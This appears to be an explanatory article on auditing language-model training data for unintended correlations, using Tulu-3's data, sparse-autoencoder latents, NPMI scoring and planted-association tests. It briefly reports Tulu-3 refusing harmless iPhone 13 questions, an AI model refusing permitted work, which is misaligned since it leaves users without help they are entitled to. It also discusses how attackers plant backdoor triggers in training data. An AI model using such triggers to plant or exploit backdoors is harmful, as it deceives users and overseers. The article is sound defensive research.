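# Finding unexpected correlations in training data through model embeddings

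## What a dataset audit looks for and what embeddings record

Tulu-3, a family of language models that the research institute Ai2 released with its training data, often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found more than 100,000 examples in the training data where the answer to a two-part problem ends with this phrase.

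A dataset audit looks for associations in the data that a model might learn without anyone having intended it, ideally before training starts. Training sets contain hundreds of thousands of texts or more, too many to read, so auditors use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and then search the numbers. The search can find only what the numbers record. A dense embedding records how similar texts are overall, and a person can read little else from it. A sparse autoencoder produces numbers that each have a short label, such as "mentions of dogs", so an auditor can look for associations that nobody has named in advance.

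### How developers make and use post-training data

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large general corpus. Post-training then teaches it, from far fewer examples, to answer requests. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe assembling such examples for Tulu-3, each made up of a prompt and a response. They took some prompts from public collections, including 100,000 from WildChat, a record of real people's conversations with chatbots, and had models write others. For maths, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a short description of an imagined person and asked it to write a problem suited to that person, then a worked solution. About 220,000 of the 939,344 prompts in the final mixture came from this procedure. They generally kept existing responses from people or leading models. GPT-4o wrote new ones for prompts that had no response or only one from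 a weaker model.

Sending one model the same instruction many thousands of times can leave the same wording in every answer. For example, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the closing phrase in Tulu-3 to a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the pretrained model learns to imitate the example responses. The training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, based on the prompt and the tokens before it, and adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. Lambert and colleagues chose a loss that counts all tokens equally, so each token in "I hope it is correct" counts as much as each token in the algebra above it.

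Preference data has a different form. Each item holds one prompt and two responses, and a judge has marked one of the two as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by maximising, on average over the data,

log s( β log (π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log (π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

where x is the prompt, y_c the preferred response and y_r the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The constant β governs how far the model may drift from that copy, and s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the model makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. Tulu-3 used a variant that corrects for the length of the responses.

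An audit of SFT data should look for features of the prompt that correlate with features of the response. An audit of preference data should compare the preferred and rejected responses. A phrase that is equally common in both has little effect, but training makes a phrase more likely if it occurs mainly in the preferred responses, whether or not it was the reason for the judge's choice. Murray and colleagues compared Tulu-3's successive checkpoints and found that DPO and the reinforcement learning after it strengthened some accidental behaviors learned in SFT and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

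### Correlations, spurious correlations and triggers

Murray and colleagues attribute this to how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks that each serve one purpose. Such data demonstrates a behaviour but seldom includes examples of where it should stop. The word "elucidate", for instance, occurs about 2,000 times in Tulu-3's data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Two rules fit these examples: write code when the user asks for it, and write code when the user's language is elaborate. Both lower the training loss, and only examples of elaborate language without code would distinguish them. Tulu-3 does produce unrequested code in reply to formally worded prompts.

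An auditor needs to keep four things separate. The first is a correlation in the data, which is established by counting how often two features occur together and comparing that with chance. Some correlations are harmless, such as texts that mention dogs also mentioning pets. By the same kind of count, 93% of the answers in Tulu-3's data to prompts with the "1.", "2." layout contain the closing phrase.

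Calling a correlation spurious means judging that the developers did not intend the model to learn it. Counting how often two features occur together cannot establish this. For example, the link between French prompts and French answers is as strong as any in a training set, and it is intended.

A trigger is a feature of a prompt that makes a trained model show a particular behaviour. Confirming one requires testing the model on prompts with and without the feature. A spurious correlation in the training data can create a trigger by accident, but it does not always do so, since other examples may have taught the model the intended rule. Even a small number of examples can have unintended effects. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in Tulu-3's data teach the model who made it, yet Murray and colleagues found that it sometimes also names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models.

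An attacker can also plant a trigger, usually by placing altered examples in a small fraction of the data. The security literature calls the result a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the structure of the data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features that the data already contains. The paper's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a tennis ball acts as a trigger although nobody planted it. An attacker who knew of it could exploit it without changing the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor in models trained only on clean data. The examples in both works are image classifiers, so they apply to text only by analogy. Still, it seems safe to conclude that an audit may find a planted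 trigger but can't tell from the statistics whether someone planted it.

### Dense embeddings

A dense embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. The embedding model that Murray and colleagues used produces 4,096. The usual way to compare two texts is to take the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v, which is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when they have little to do with each other. A computer can use this measure to quickly find the texts most similar to a given text, or to sort a dataset into clusters.

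A reader can't interpret any single one of the 4,096 numbers, however, and the overall similarity between embeddings mixes topic, wording and layout. Lambert and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to remove training prompts that overlapped with their test questions. Embeddings could in principle have caught paraphrases, but the team found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from questions that were only of the same type, and went back to matching runs of eight tokens. Murray and colleagues found that embeddings of whole prompts mixed meaning with syntax. They got better results by having a language model write ten short descriptions of each prompt (such as "uses formal vocabulary") and embedding those.

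Topic also tends to obscure a text's other properties in embeddings. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops. They wanted a text that was itself stuck in a loop, and a search with a sparse autoencoder found one, a passage that kept repeating the same few words of French. Accidental associations in training data often involve how a text is written rather than its topic.

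### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Activations contain a lot of information but are hard to interpret, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from the hypothesis that this happens because the model represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to recover the directions by searching for a large set of them in which each activation can be rebuilt from just a few.

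A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. From an activation x it computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and from a it computes a reconstruction of the original,

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec are what training adjusts, and σ is a simple function that, in the common version, replaces negative values with zero. The list a is longer than x, and each of its entries is a latent. Training minimises

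‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant λ. Every active latent adds to the penalty, so the network does best when it describes each token with a few latents that fit it closely. The network could also reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by making all its latents small and the columns of W_dec correspondingly large, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of those columns. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common alternative that drops the penalty and sets all but the K largest latents to zero. In both versions, only the autoencoder is trained, while the language model stays frozen (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

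Training produces latents without labels. To label one, Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten random passages on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not, and ask what the first ten have in common. The resulting label is a guess from a small sample, and its quality varies. To test labels, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model predict, from the label alone, where the latent would be active in other texts, and scored the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five latents in one of their autoencoders, the scores ranged from 0.57 for a label about the number 5 to −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object", a label that was therefore worthless as a description.

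So far, each token has its own list of latents, but an audit needs one list per document. Jiang and colleagues get it by taking each latent's maximum value across all the document's tokens. The table gives an example with invented values for the response "The sum is 7. I hope it is correct." and an autoencoder with only four latents. All four latents are zero on the tokens it omits.

| Latent and its label | sum | 7 | I | hope | correct | Maximum |
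|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: arithmetic | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 2: expressions of hope | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 3: correctness of an answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4: mentions of dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The document's SAE embedding is the last column, (3.4, 4.0, 2.6, 0). If the auditor only wants to know which concepts are present, the embedding becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The auditor can then count concepts across many documents.

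Taking the maximum works well for finding stray phrases. If the same hopeful sentence came at the end of a solution a hundred times as long, the average of latent 2 would fall to a hundredth of its value, but the maximum would still be 4.0. However, the embedding does not record how often a concept occurs or where, so a text that expresses hope once gets the same entry as one that expresses it in every line.

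The activations come from a language model called the reader model, which need not be the model trained on the data. Jiang and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a 65,536-latent autoencoder from the company Goodfire, to examine data used to train a much smaller model. The same reader and autoencoder can therefore be used on many datasets.

The set of latents also limits what an audit can detect, because a concept without its own latent will not appear in the results. The latents depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder, in this case a collection of chatbot conversations. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents and suspect that the shortfall is related to Goodfire's removal of many harmful features, so an audit for harmful content may miss some of it. A latent may also cover less than its label suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe one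 that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because two other latents were active on the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't". Counting apostrophes with the first latent alone would therefore give too low a total.

### Open search and targeted search

In a targeted search, the auditor starts from a named concept, an example or a behaviour. For example, Murray and colleagues knew from testing Tulu-3 that it refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Because they already knew what to look for, searching the training data for the phone's name was enough to find several examples in which the response refuses to give its technical details.

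In an open search, the auditor doesn't name a feature, behaviour or label to look for. Jiang and colleagues compared the latents of prompts with the latents of responses across a sample of Tulu-3's data and found a link between maths problems and expressions of hope, without having searched for either.

Peng and colleagues distinguish targeted work, which takes a concept as input, from open work, which produces one as output. A concept as familiar as hope can be "unknown" in this sense if the auditor does not know that it is the one to look at. They use the distinction to explain why sparse autoencoders had lost to simpler methods at detecting concepts that the experimenter had specified, yet had given good results at proposing concepts. In their position paper, they sort existing results into two groups but do not claim that the line between them is strict. Murray and colleagues, who work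 backwards from a model's observed behaviour to its data, regard the two directions as complementary.

Either search produces a candidate, a statement that documents with one feature tend to have another. It may be false because a label is wrong or because a single word activated both latents. But as Peng and colleagues point out, the auditor can then test the candidate without the autoencoder, by having a person or a language model mark the texts directly for the concept and counting again. A poor latent therefore leads to some wasted checking, whereas in a detector it would have corrupted the result. The recount corrects only false alarms, since associations that the latents missed never become candidates.

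A recount can confirm that the correlation is in the data. Testing whether a model has learned it requires prompts with and without the feature, and showing that these particular examples taught it requires changing them and retraining the model. These checks don't establish whether the correlation is spurious. Jiang and colleagues traced "I hope it is correct" to a formatting instruction but still could not tell whether the developers had wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

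## How correlated features are found without a query

Jiang and colleagues search a dataset without a query by checking whether each pair of latents occurs in the same documents more often than chance predicts. They first reduce each SAE embedding to ones and zeros, then count the documents that contain both latents of a pair and score the count. They discard pairs that score highly for uninteresting reasons and read the texts in which the remaining pairs occur. The main difficulties are the number of pairs, which runs into the billions, and the quality of the labels.

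### Scoring a pair of latents

Linguists have long used the same kind of count to find words that go together, such as "strong" and "tea". Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought in mutual information, a quantity from information theory. In its pointwise form (PMI), the score for two features i and j is

PMI(i,j) = ln [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ].

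In an audit, P(i) is the share of documents that contain latent i, and P(i,j) is the share that contain both i and j. If the two latents are unrelated, P(i,j) is about equal to P(i)P(j) and the score is about zero. The fraction P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)) equals P(i|j) / P(i), so a value of 10 means that i is ten times as common in documents with j as in the whole dataset.

The trouble with PMI is that its maximum depends on how common the features are. Two latents that occur only together, in one document out of 10,000, score 9.2. Two latents that occur only together, but in half of all documents, score 0.69. If two latents never meet, the score is minus infinity. Gerlof Bouma (2009), in *Normalized (Pointwise) Mutual Information in Collocation Extraction*, solved this by dividing by −ln P(i,j):

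NPMI(i,j) = ln [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / −ln P(i,j).

NPMI is 1 for features that occur only together, 0 for unrelated features, and −1, as a limit, for features that never meet.

Jiang and colleagues apply this formula to latents instead of words. A latent can stand for a tone, a topic or a layout, so the counts can reveal associations that no single word would. Pairing latents doesn't require labels, unlike most earlier searches for spurious correlations, which looked for features that correlate with a dataset's own labels, such as "written by a person" and "written by a model".

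### NPMI and conditional occurrence

The team also considered a simpler measure, conditional occurrence, which is the larger of P(i|j) and P(j|i). A value of 0.9 means one of the latents appears in nine in ten of the documents that contain the other. The table compares the two measures on invented counts for a dataset of 10,000 documents.

| Documents with i | Documents with j | Documents with both | Expected by chance | NPMI | Conditional occurrence |
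|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 45 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

For the pair with 50 documents each, P(i) and P(j) are 0.005 and P(i,j) is 0.0045. The ratio is 0.0045 / 0.000025 = 180, and NPMI is ln 180 / −ln 0.0045 = 5.19 / 5.40, or about 0.96. For the pair with 5,000 documents each, the ratio is 1.8 and NPMI is about 0.74. Conditional occurrence is 0.9 for both pairs because it does not correct for how common a latent is. Two unrelated latents that each appear in half of the documents would score 0.5.

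Jiang and colleagues plotted both measures for a million pairs of latents from 5,000 documents of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. Many more pairs had a high conditional occurrence than a high NPMI, which made a cutoff for conditional occurrence harder to choose, so they mainly used NPMI. They later checked that the pairs selected by NPMI also had high conditional occurrence.

That check doesn't cover the pairs that NPMI rejects. When i is present in 50 documents and j in 5,000, NPMI is only 0.11 even though 90% of the documents with i also contain j. NPMI is symmetric, so it gives a low score to an association that runs in only one direction. Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, criticized the measures that linguists use for the same reason, since most of them treat an association between two words as equally strong in both directions. He recommended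 a measure that distinguishes the two directions.

This matters for an audit because a trigger can be rare while the behaviour it sets off is common. For example, most uses of the word "elucidate" in Tulu-3's data come from a coding dataset, but most code in the data is unrelated to the word. An auditor worried about such cases could also rank pairs by P(j|i) − P(j), with a minimum number of shared documents. For the pair with 50 and 5,000 documents, this difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In the other direction, P(i|j) − P(i) is only 0.009 − 0.005 = 0.004.

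### Chance and frequency filters

An autoencoder with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs of latents, so even very unlikely coincidences will occur. Two unrelated latents that are each present in 5 of 10,000 documents have about a 0.25% chance of sharing at least one document. A single shared document gives them an NPMI of 0.65, which is above the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used on real text. If 1% of the latents were this rare, they would form about 214,000 pairs, and around 535 of those would reach 0.65 by chance.

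Pairs of rare words cause the same problem in linguistics. *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* reports that PMI works much better when co-occurrences involving rare words get less weight. Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, adds a significance test to PMI, based on how probable the observed count would be if the two words were independent. Damani found that the resulting measure did better than other co-occurrence measures on many public datasets.

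A test like this would also suit latents. If two unrelated latents each appear in five documents, the probability that they share three of them is about 6 in 10 billion. Even if the latents in all 2.1 billion pairs were this rare, only about one pair would share three documents by chance.

Jiang and colleagues used a simpler remedy, dropping latents that occur in very few or very many documents, because NPMI can be distorted in both cases. When comparing chat models, they kept only latents present in more than 1% of documents.

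The effect of a 1% minimum frequency depends on the sample size. The chat comparison used about 1,000 prompts, so 1% meant ten documents. In a sample of 10,000, the size the team drew from Tulu-3's data, 1% would mean 100 documents, far more than needed to rule out chance. Two latents that each appear in 20 documents must share five of them to exceed an NPMI of 0.6, and fewer than one such pair would be expected by chance among 2.1 billion pairs. Raising the minimum from 20 documents to 100 therefore mostly shortens the list of pairs to read.

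A search with a 1% minimum frequency would also miss some of Tulu-3's known problems. Murray and colleagues found unintended behaviour linked to the phrase "I hope it is correct", the word "elucidate", and 220 prompts that teach the model who made it. The phrase ends more than 100,000 answers in the full data, so a sample of 10,000 should contain over 1,000 of them, well above the minimum. "Elucidate" has about 2,000 uses, or roughly 21 in the sample, and the 220 prompts would appear only two or three times, so the search would miss both.

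A larger sample makes rare associations easier to tell from chance if the minimum is a number of documents rather than a percentage. Across all 939,344 prompts, two unrelated latents that each appear in 220 documents would share about 0.05 documents on average, so a real association covering most of the 220 would be obvious. However, the reader model would have to process the whole dataset.

These calculations assume that unrelated latents are scattered at random. Real documents differ in length and source, which creates associations that aren't due to chance but are of little interest. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 documents are very long, and two latents each occur in half of the long documents and nowhere else. If they have no other connection, they will share about 25 documents and have an NPMI of 0.77. No frequency filter or significance test would remove this pair. The auditor would have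 to notice that all 25 documents are long, or compare documents of similar length from the start.

### Removing uninteresting pairs

Most pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, such as dogs and pets. To remove them, Jiang and colleagues compute a dense embedding of each latent's label and keep only pairs whose labels have a low cosine similarity. On real text, they kept pairs with NPMI above 0.6 and similarity below 0.2. In tests with correlations planted in 10,000 texts, they raised the NPMI cutoff to 0.8.

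A language model then drops the latents whose labels it classifies as syntactic. It is instructed to keep labels about a specific concept, topic, object or style, and to drop those about generic formatting, grammar or sentence structure.

A further filter removes pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens. Such pairs usually come from a bad label or from one word that activates both latents. For example, one latent labelled "black holes" was active only on the token "black". It would appear associated with a latent for colours in any text that mentions a black car, and the two labels differ enough to pass the similarity filter.

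All of these steps can remove real findings. For example, Tulu-3 sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models. In the training data, the latents for questions about a model's maker and for statements about it would probably have similar labels, so the similarity filter would discard their association as obvious. The syntactic filter could remove latents for layout, even though the prompt's "1.", "2." layout was one of the features correlated with "I hope it is correct". An auditor looking for accidental triggers may want to loosen this filter and accept a longer list.

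The remaining results are only pairs of labels. The team's software package, *interp embed*, can list the documents in which a latent is most active and mark the tokens that activated it. The auditor reads the texts that activate both latents, decides whether the pattern matters, and describes it in their own words. This description is often broader or more exact than either label. In Tulu-3's data, for example, the latents indicated only "hope", and finding the repeated sentence required reading the examples.

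To see how many pairs were real, Jiang and colleagues had an LLM judge mark 1,000 documents for each latent's concept and recomputed NPMI from the judge's marks. They limited this to a subset because of the expense. The recount depends on how the judge understands the label. They also told the judge to count a feature as present even if the text was merely "related to the feature's concept". This generous standard may make two loosely related concepts seem to occur together more often than they do.

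### Pairing prompts with responses

Counting latents across whole documents does not show whether a feature belongs to the prompt or the response. For SFT data, Jiang and colleagues therefore embed the prompt and response separately, then pair prompt latents with response latents. P(i,j) becomes the share of examples with i in the prompt and j in the response. A pair can now contain the same latent twice, and the order matters, so there are 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, possible pairs.

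The conditional probability P(j|i) is especially useful because it estimates how often the training data shows the behaviour when the prompt has the feature. Murray and colleagues' count gives 0.93 for the "1.", "2." layout and the closing phrase.

The comparison of chat models shows how much selection can happen after pairs are scored. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, answered the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of prompt and response latents whose NPMI rose with each new model. Requiring an NPMI above 0.5 and applying the 1% filter left about 70 pairs, which they sorted by the increase from the oldest model to the newest. They then picked one pair "largely out of interest". This pair linked prompts about staying in character during role-play with responses labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena".

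The response latent's original label was too narrow. When the team relabelled the latent from the responses themselves, the new label described giving objects and settings a will of their own. To test this, they had GPT-4o generate 185 new role-play prompts, and an LLM judge found that newer models personified objects more often. Because the researchers chose this pair by hand, the result gives little indication of how many of the other 69 pairs would pass a similar test. An auditor should relabel a latent before accepting or rejecting a pair, since the original label here would have suggested the wrong test.

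### Dataset diffing

Dataset diffing compares how common each latent is in two datasets. For datasets A and B, the score of latent i is

d(i) = P_A(i) − P_B(i),

where P_A(i) is the share of documents in A that contain i. If there are several datasets to compare with, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest share found in any of them, so a latent scores well only if it sets the target apart from all the others. Their appendix counts a latent as present if it is active on at least one token. The main text asks for more than one, which would make the count less sensitive to stray activations.

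They take up to 200 latents with the largest differences above 0.03 and relabel each from examples in the data. They then give a language model the texts with the active tokens marked and have it merge overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses, ignoring any latent whose description does not fit the marked tokens. An LLM judge then checks every document for each hypothesis, and they accept a hypothesis if the judge finds a difference of more than one percentage point.

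Diffing is useful after a correlation search. Once the auditor knows that some answers contain an odd phrase, they can split the data into examples with and without the phrase and compare the prompts. Latents that are much more common in prompts from the first group might be part of what triggers the phrase. Jiang and colleagues combined correlations and comparisons of this kind to get five candidate features in Tulu-3's prompts. Preference data is already split into preferred and rejected responses, so diffing can be the first step there.

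Diffing subtracts frequencies, so it favors common features, whereas NPMI favors rare ones. A latent present in 2% of A and never in B has a difference of 0.02 and misses the cutoff, while one that rises from 50% to 54% passes. Diffing can easily miss a rare feature that occurs in only one dataset, even though that feature may be more interesting than a small change in a common one. If the auditor already has a phrase to split on, NPMI between the phrase and each prompt latent would give the rare feature more weight.

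### Limits of latents and labels

A bad label can let a trivial pair through or cause the auditor to overlook an important one. One solution is to relabel the latents using the dataset under study. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled all their latents for a retrieval test, results improved on datasets similar to the texts used for labelling. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for labelling latents, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents with a language model would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the model. At the same price per latent, 65,536 labels would cost about $57 or $371. EleutherAI also found that the labels were similar to those people write.

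Relabelling does not help if the latent itself is unsuitable. Many latents in Goodfire's autoencoder overlap, and 537 have the label "Offensive request from the user". Each covers only some offensive requests, so it is rarer than the concept as a whole and more likely to fall below the frequency filter. Grouping latents with nearly identical labels before counting could avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. If the gaps are random, they have little effect on the search. Suppose latent i is active in only 25 of the 50 documents that contain its concept, so it shares 22 documents with j instead of 45. NPMI falls from 0.96 to about 0.85, which is still well above the cutoff. The gaps do more harm if they fall on the documents where the two features occur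 together. For example, a general latent for maths problems might be inactive on the numbered ones, and its counts would then show no link with the closing phrase. The search could find the link only through the more specific latent, and only if that latent has a usable label and is common enough.

Taking the maximum across tokens has its own drawbacks. One mistaken activation is enough to mark a latent as present, and this is more likely in a long document than in a short one. The binary count also discards repetition. According to *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*, counting each time two words occur together works better than counting the contexts that contain both, as binarized embeddings do. Jiang and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to measure how strongly a property appears at its peak in a text, and they did not investigate alternatives in depth.

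One alternative is to train the autoencoder on dense embeddings of whole documents, so tokens don't need to be combined. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports that features from such autoencoders were easier to interpret than those from autoencoders trained on a language model's activations. But an autoencoder can only recover what the dense embedding has kept. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on the dense embeddings of 10,000 chatbot responses to predict which latents were present. Some latents were much harder to predict than others that were about equally common. The hard ones included mentions of web addresses and command-line arguments, and their labels were about as accurate as those of the easy ones. Small details like these may well be lost in a dense embedding.

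The tool also limits which texts an audit can cover. Goodfire's interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts shorter than that. This excludes many long solutions and records of AI agents at work. An auditor could shorten long texts, but cutting off the end would remove the part where "I hope it is correct" occurs. Splitting the texts into pieces would keep the ending, but the auditor would then need to combine the latents from each text's pieces before counting.

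Labels are missing for 4,015 of the 65,536 latents (6%), but about 255 million pairs (12%) include at least one of these latents. These pairs have no label similarity, and the auditor has nothing to read for them. The team suspects that the gaps are related to the removal of harmful features, and one of their retrieval results fits this. For a query about sexually explicit text in the Pile, the SAE search scored 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while dense embeddings combined with phrases from a language model scored 0.44. However, this is only one query, and a poor choice of latents could also explain the low SAE score.

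### Smaller reader models and other autoencoders

The reader model doesn't have to be the model trained on the data, so an auditor could save money by using a small one. Jiang and colleagues compared their usual reader, Llama 3.3 70B, with Llama 3.1 8B. As far as they know, the two models' autoencoders had the same design, number of latents and training data, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the reader's size.

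They took 1,000 texts each from the Pile, biology paper abstracts and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. From each set, they sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts. An LLM judge marked whether each text had the property in the latent's label, and they compared these marks with the latent's activity using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of texts activating the latent that have the property with the share of texts having the property that activate the latent.

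With fresh labels, the larger reader scored clearly higher on GPT-5's answers, which resemble the chat data used to train the autoencoder. On the Pile and the biology abstracts, the two readers scored about the same. With the original labels, scores were similarly distributed across all three sets for the 70B latents, and fairly stable but more spread out for the 8B latents. The team concluded that improving the scores would probably require changing the autoencoders, not using a larger reader. However, the test covered only common latents, and those present in 1% of texts or fewer, the kind a rare trigger would involve, may behave differently.

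Changing the autoencoder had a greater effect. The team repeated its main tests with two autoencoders, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The Gemma model had only gone through pretraining, and the latents' labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. In dataset diffing, both autoencoders recovered some known differences but did notably worse than the Llama autoencoder, and the larger did better than the smaller.

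To test whether correlations could be found, the team mixed ten texts with a planted association into every 1,000 documents. The larger Gemma autoencoder found some of the planted associations, along with many more irrelevant pairs, while the smaller one found none. One planted association was between Croatian text and emojis, and the smaller autoencoder had no latent whose label contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

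The Gemma and Llama setups differ in model family, size, training and labels, so the tests don't show which of these made the Gemma results worse. The comparison between the two Gemma autoencoders is easier to interpret because they share the same reader, and it suggests that the number of latents matters. Retrieval tests with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters support this. A larger reader and more latents both improved performance, but the number of latents had the larger effect, and with 16,000 latents the two readers performed about equally well.

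## Tests in which the correlation is known in advance

An auditor who searches real data can read the results to see how many are correct, but can't tell how many associations the search missed. Measuring the misses requires data with a known association. Researchers can plant one or use a dataset with a documented shortcut, a feature that lets a classifier guess the right label without doing the intended task.

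### Planted associations in the Pile

Jiang and colleagues had a language model write Croatian text with many emojis, discussions of the rules of baseball in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. They mixed these into ordinary text from the Pile. The economics text counts as two associations, one of economics with academic tone and one of economics with conservatism, so the tests have four in all.

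The first test added 10 planted texts to 990 from the Pile. The team looked at pairs of latents with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels, and these included pairs that matched the planted associations. For comparison, they gave a language model the same kind of dataset and asked for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features, "even if small". Counting latents gives the same result in any order, but when the team shuffled the texts ten times, the language model found the planted associations in some orders and missed them in others. This happened even at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words.

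The second test used 10,000 texts, of which 10 to 100 (0.1% to 1.0%) were planted. The search kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 and a label similarity below 0.2. It recovered the planted associations, and the share of kept pairs that were relevant grew as the team planted more texts.

The language model could not read all 10,000 texts at once, so it read them in ten batches of 1,000 and again suggested up to ten correlations for each batch. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each planted association.

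| Planted association | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1.0% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 1.0%, the model found each of the four associations in at least one batch, so an auditor who read all its suggestions would have seen them all. At 0.2%, it missed three of them entirely. There is no figure for the model at 0.1%, the lowest rate at which the team ran the search with latents.

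Part of the model's difficulty comes from the batches. At a rate of 0.2%, a batch of 1,000 texts contains two planted texts on average, which is hardly a pattern. The search with latents counted across all 10,000 texts and had 20 planted texts to work with. The model could also name only ten correlations per batch, while the list of latent pairs had no such limit. The table is thus a fair comparison of two procedures that an auditor might use, but it is weaker evidence of how well a language model notices a correlation when it has enough examples. The first test is better evidence of that, because the model could read all the texts together and its answers still depended on their order.

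### Limits of the injection tests

Jiang and colleagues decided which pairs were relevant by matching keywords against the latents' labels. For the Croatian texts, one label had to contain "croatian", "russian" or "slavic" and the other "emoticon" or "emoji". For economics and academic tone, one label had to contain "economic", "political" or "business" and the other "academic" or "formal".

Keywords are a loose standard because they can match unrelated labels. Some of the keywords for conservatism are word stems, such as "communis" and "libert", which suggests that the team searched for the letters anywhere in a label. If so, "formal" would also match "informal", and a pair linking business to informal language would count as a discovery of academic tone. The conservatism keyword "free" could match a label about free software. A stricter test would check that the planted texts are the ones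 that activate both latents. It would also run the search on the same background text before planting anything, to see which matching pairs were already there.

The keywords also come from someone who knows the planted association. A keyword match shows that a relevant pair is in the list, but not that an auditor reading the list would notice it among the others. Testing that would mean giving the list to an auditor who doesn't know the association and recording what they report.

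The planted associations were strong because the texts were written to combine the two features. Only a strong association passes the NPMI cutoff of 0.8. Suppose two latents occur together in exactly the 10 planted texts out of 10,000. If one of them occurs nowhere else, the other can be active in at most 39 documents in total for the pair to pass. An emoji latent that is active in every Croatian text and in 30 other documents would therefore miss the cutoff. At the cutoff of 0.6 that the team used on real text, the limit rises to 158 documents. The planted texts also need to combine the features consistently, since two latents that each occur in 10 documents must share at least five to exceed 0.8.

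Academic tone is common in the Pile because it contains many research abstracts, so a general latent for that tone would have failed by a wide margin. The search must have found that association through narrower latents. A rare trigger for a common behaviour, such as a word that makes a model refuse, may be harder to find because the behaviour may have no narrow latent.

Four associations are also too few to estimate what fraction the search would miss in general. A method that finds half of such associations would find all four about 6% of the time, and two of these four come from the same texts. The tests also did not separate prompts from responses, which an audit of SFT data does. The planted features occurred in the same document and usually ran through the whole text, whereas "I hope it is correct" is a single closing sentence.

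Jiang and colleagues also tested dataset diffing on data with known differences. One test used film descriptions sorted by genre. In the other, a model answered 500 prompts in its ordinary tone and in 14 others. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the true difference and gave 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For the "organized" tone, the model was told to answer as a list of frequently asked questions, and one of the top latents was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. That latent describes the visible difference well, perhaps better than the word "organized" does.

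### Reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

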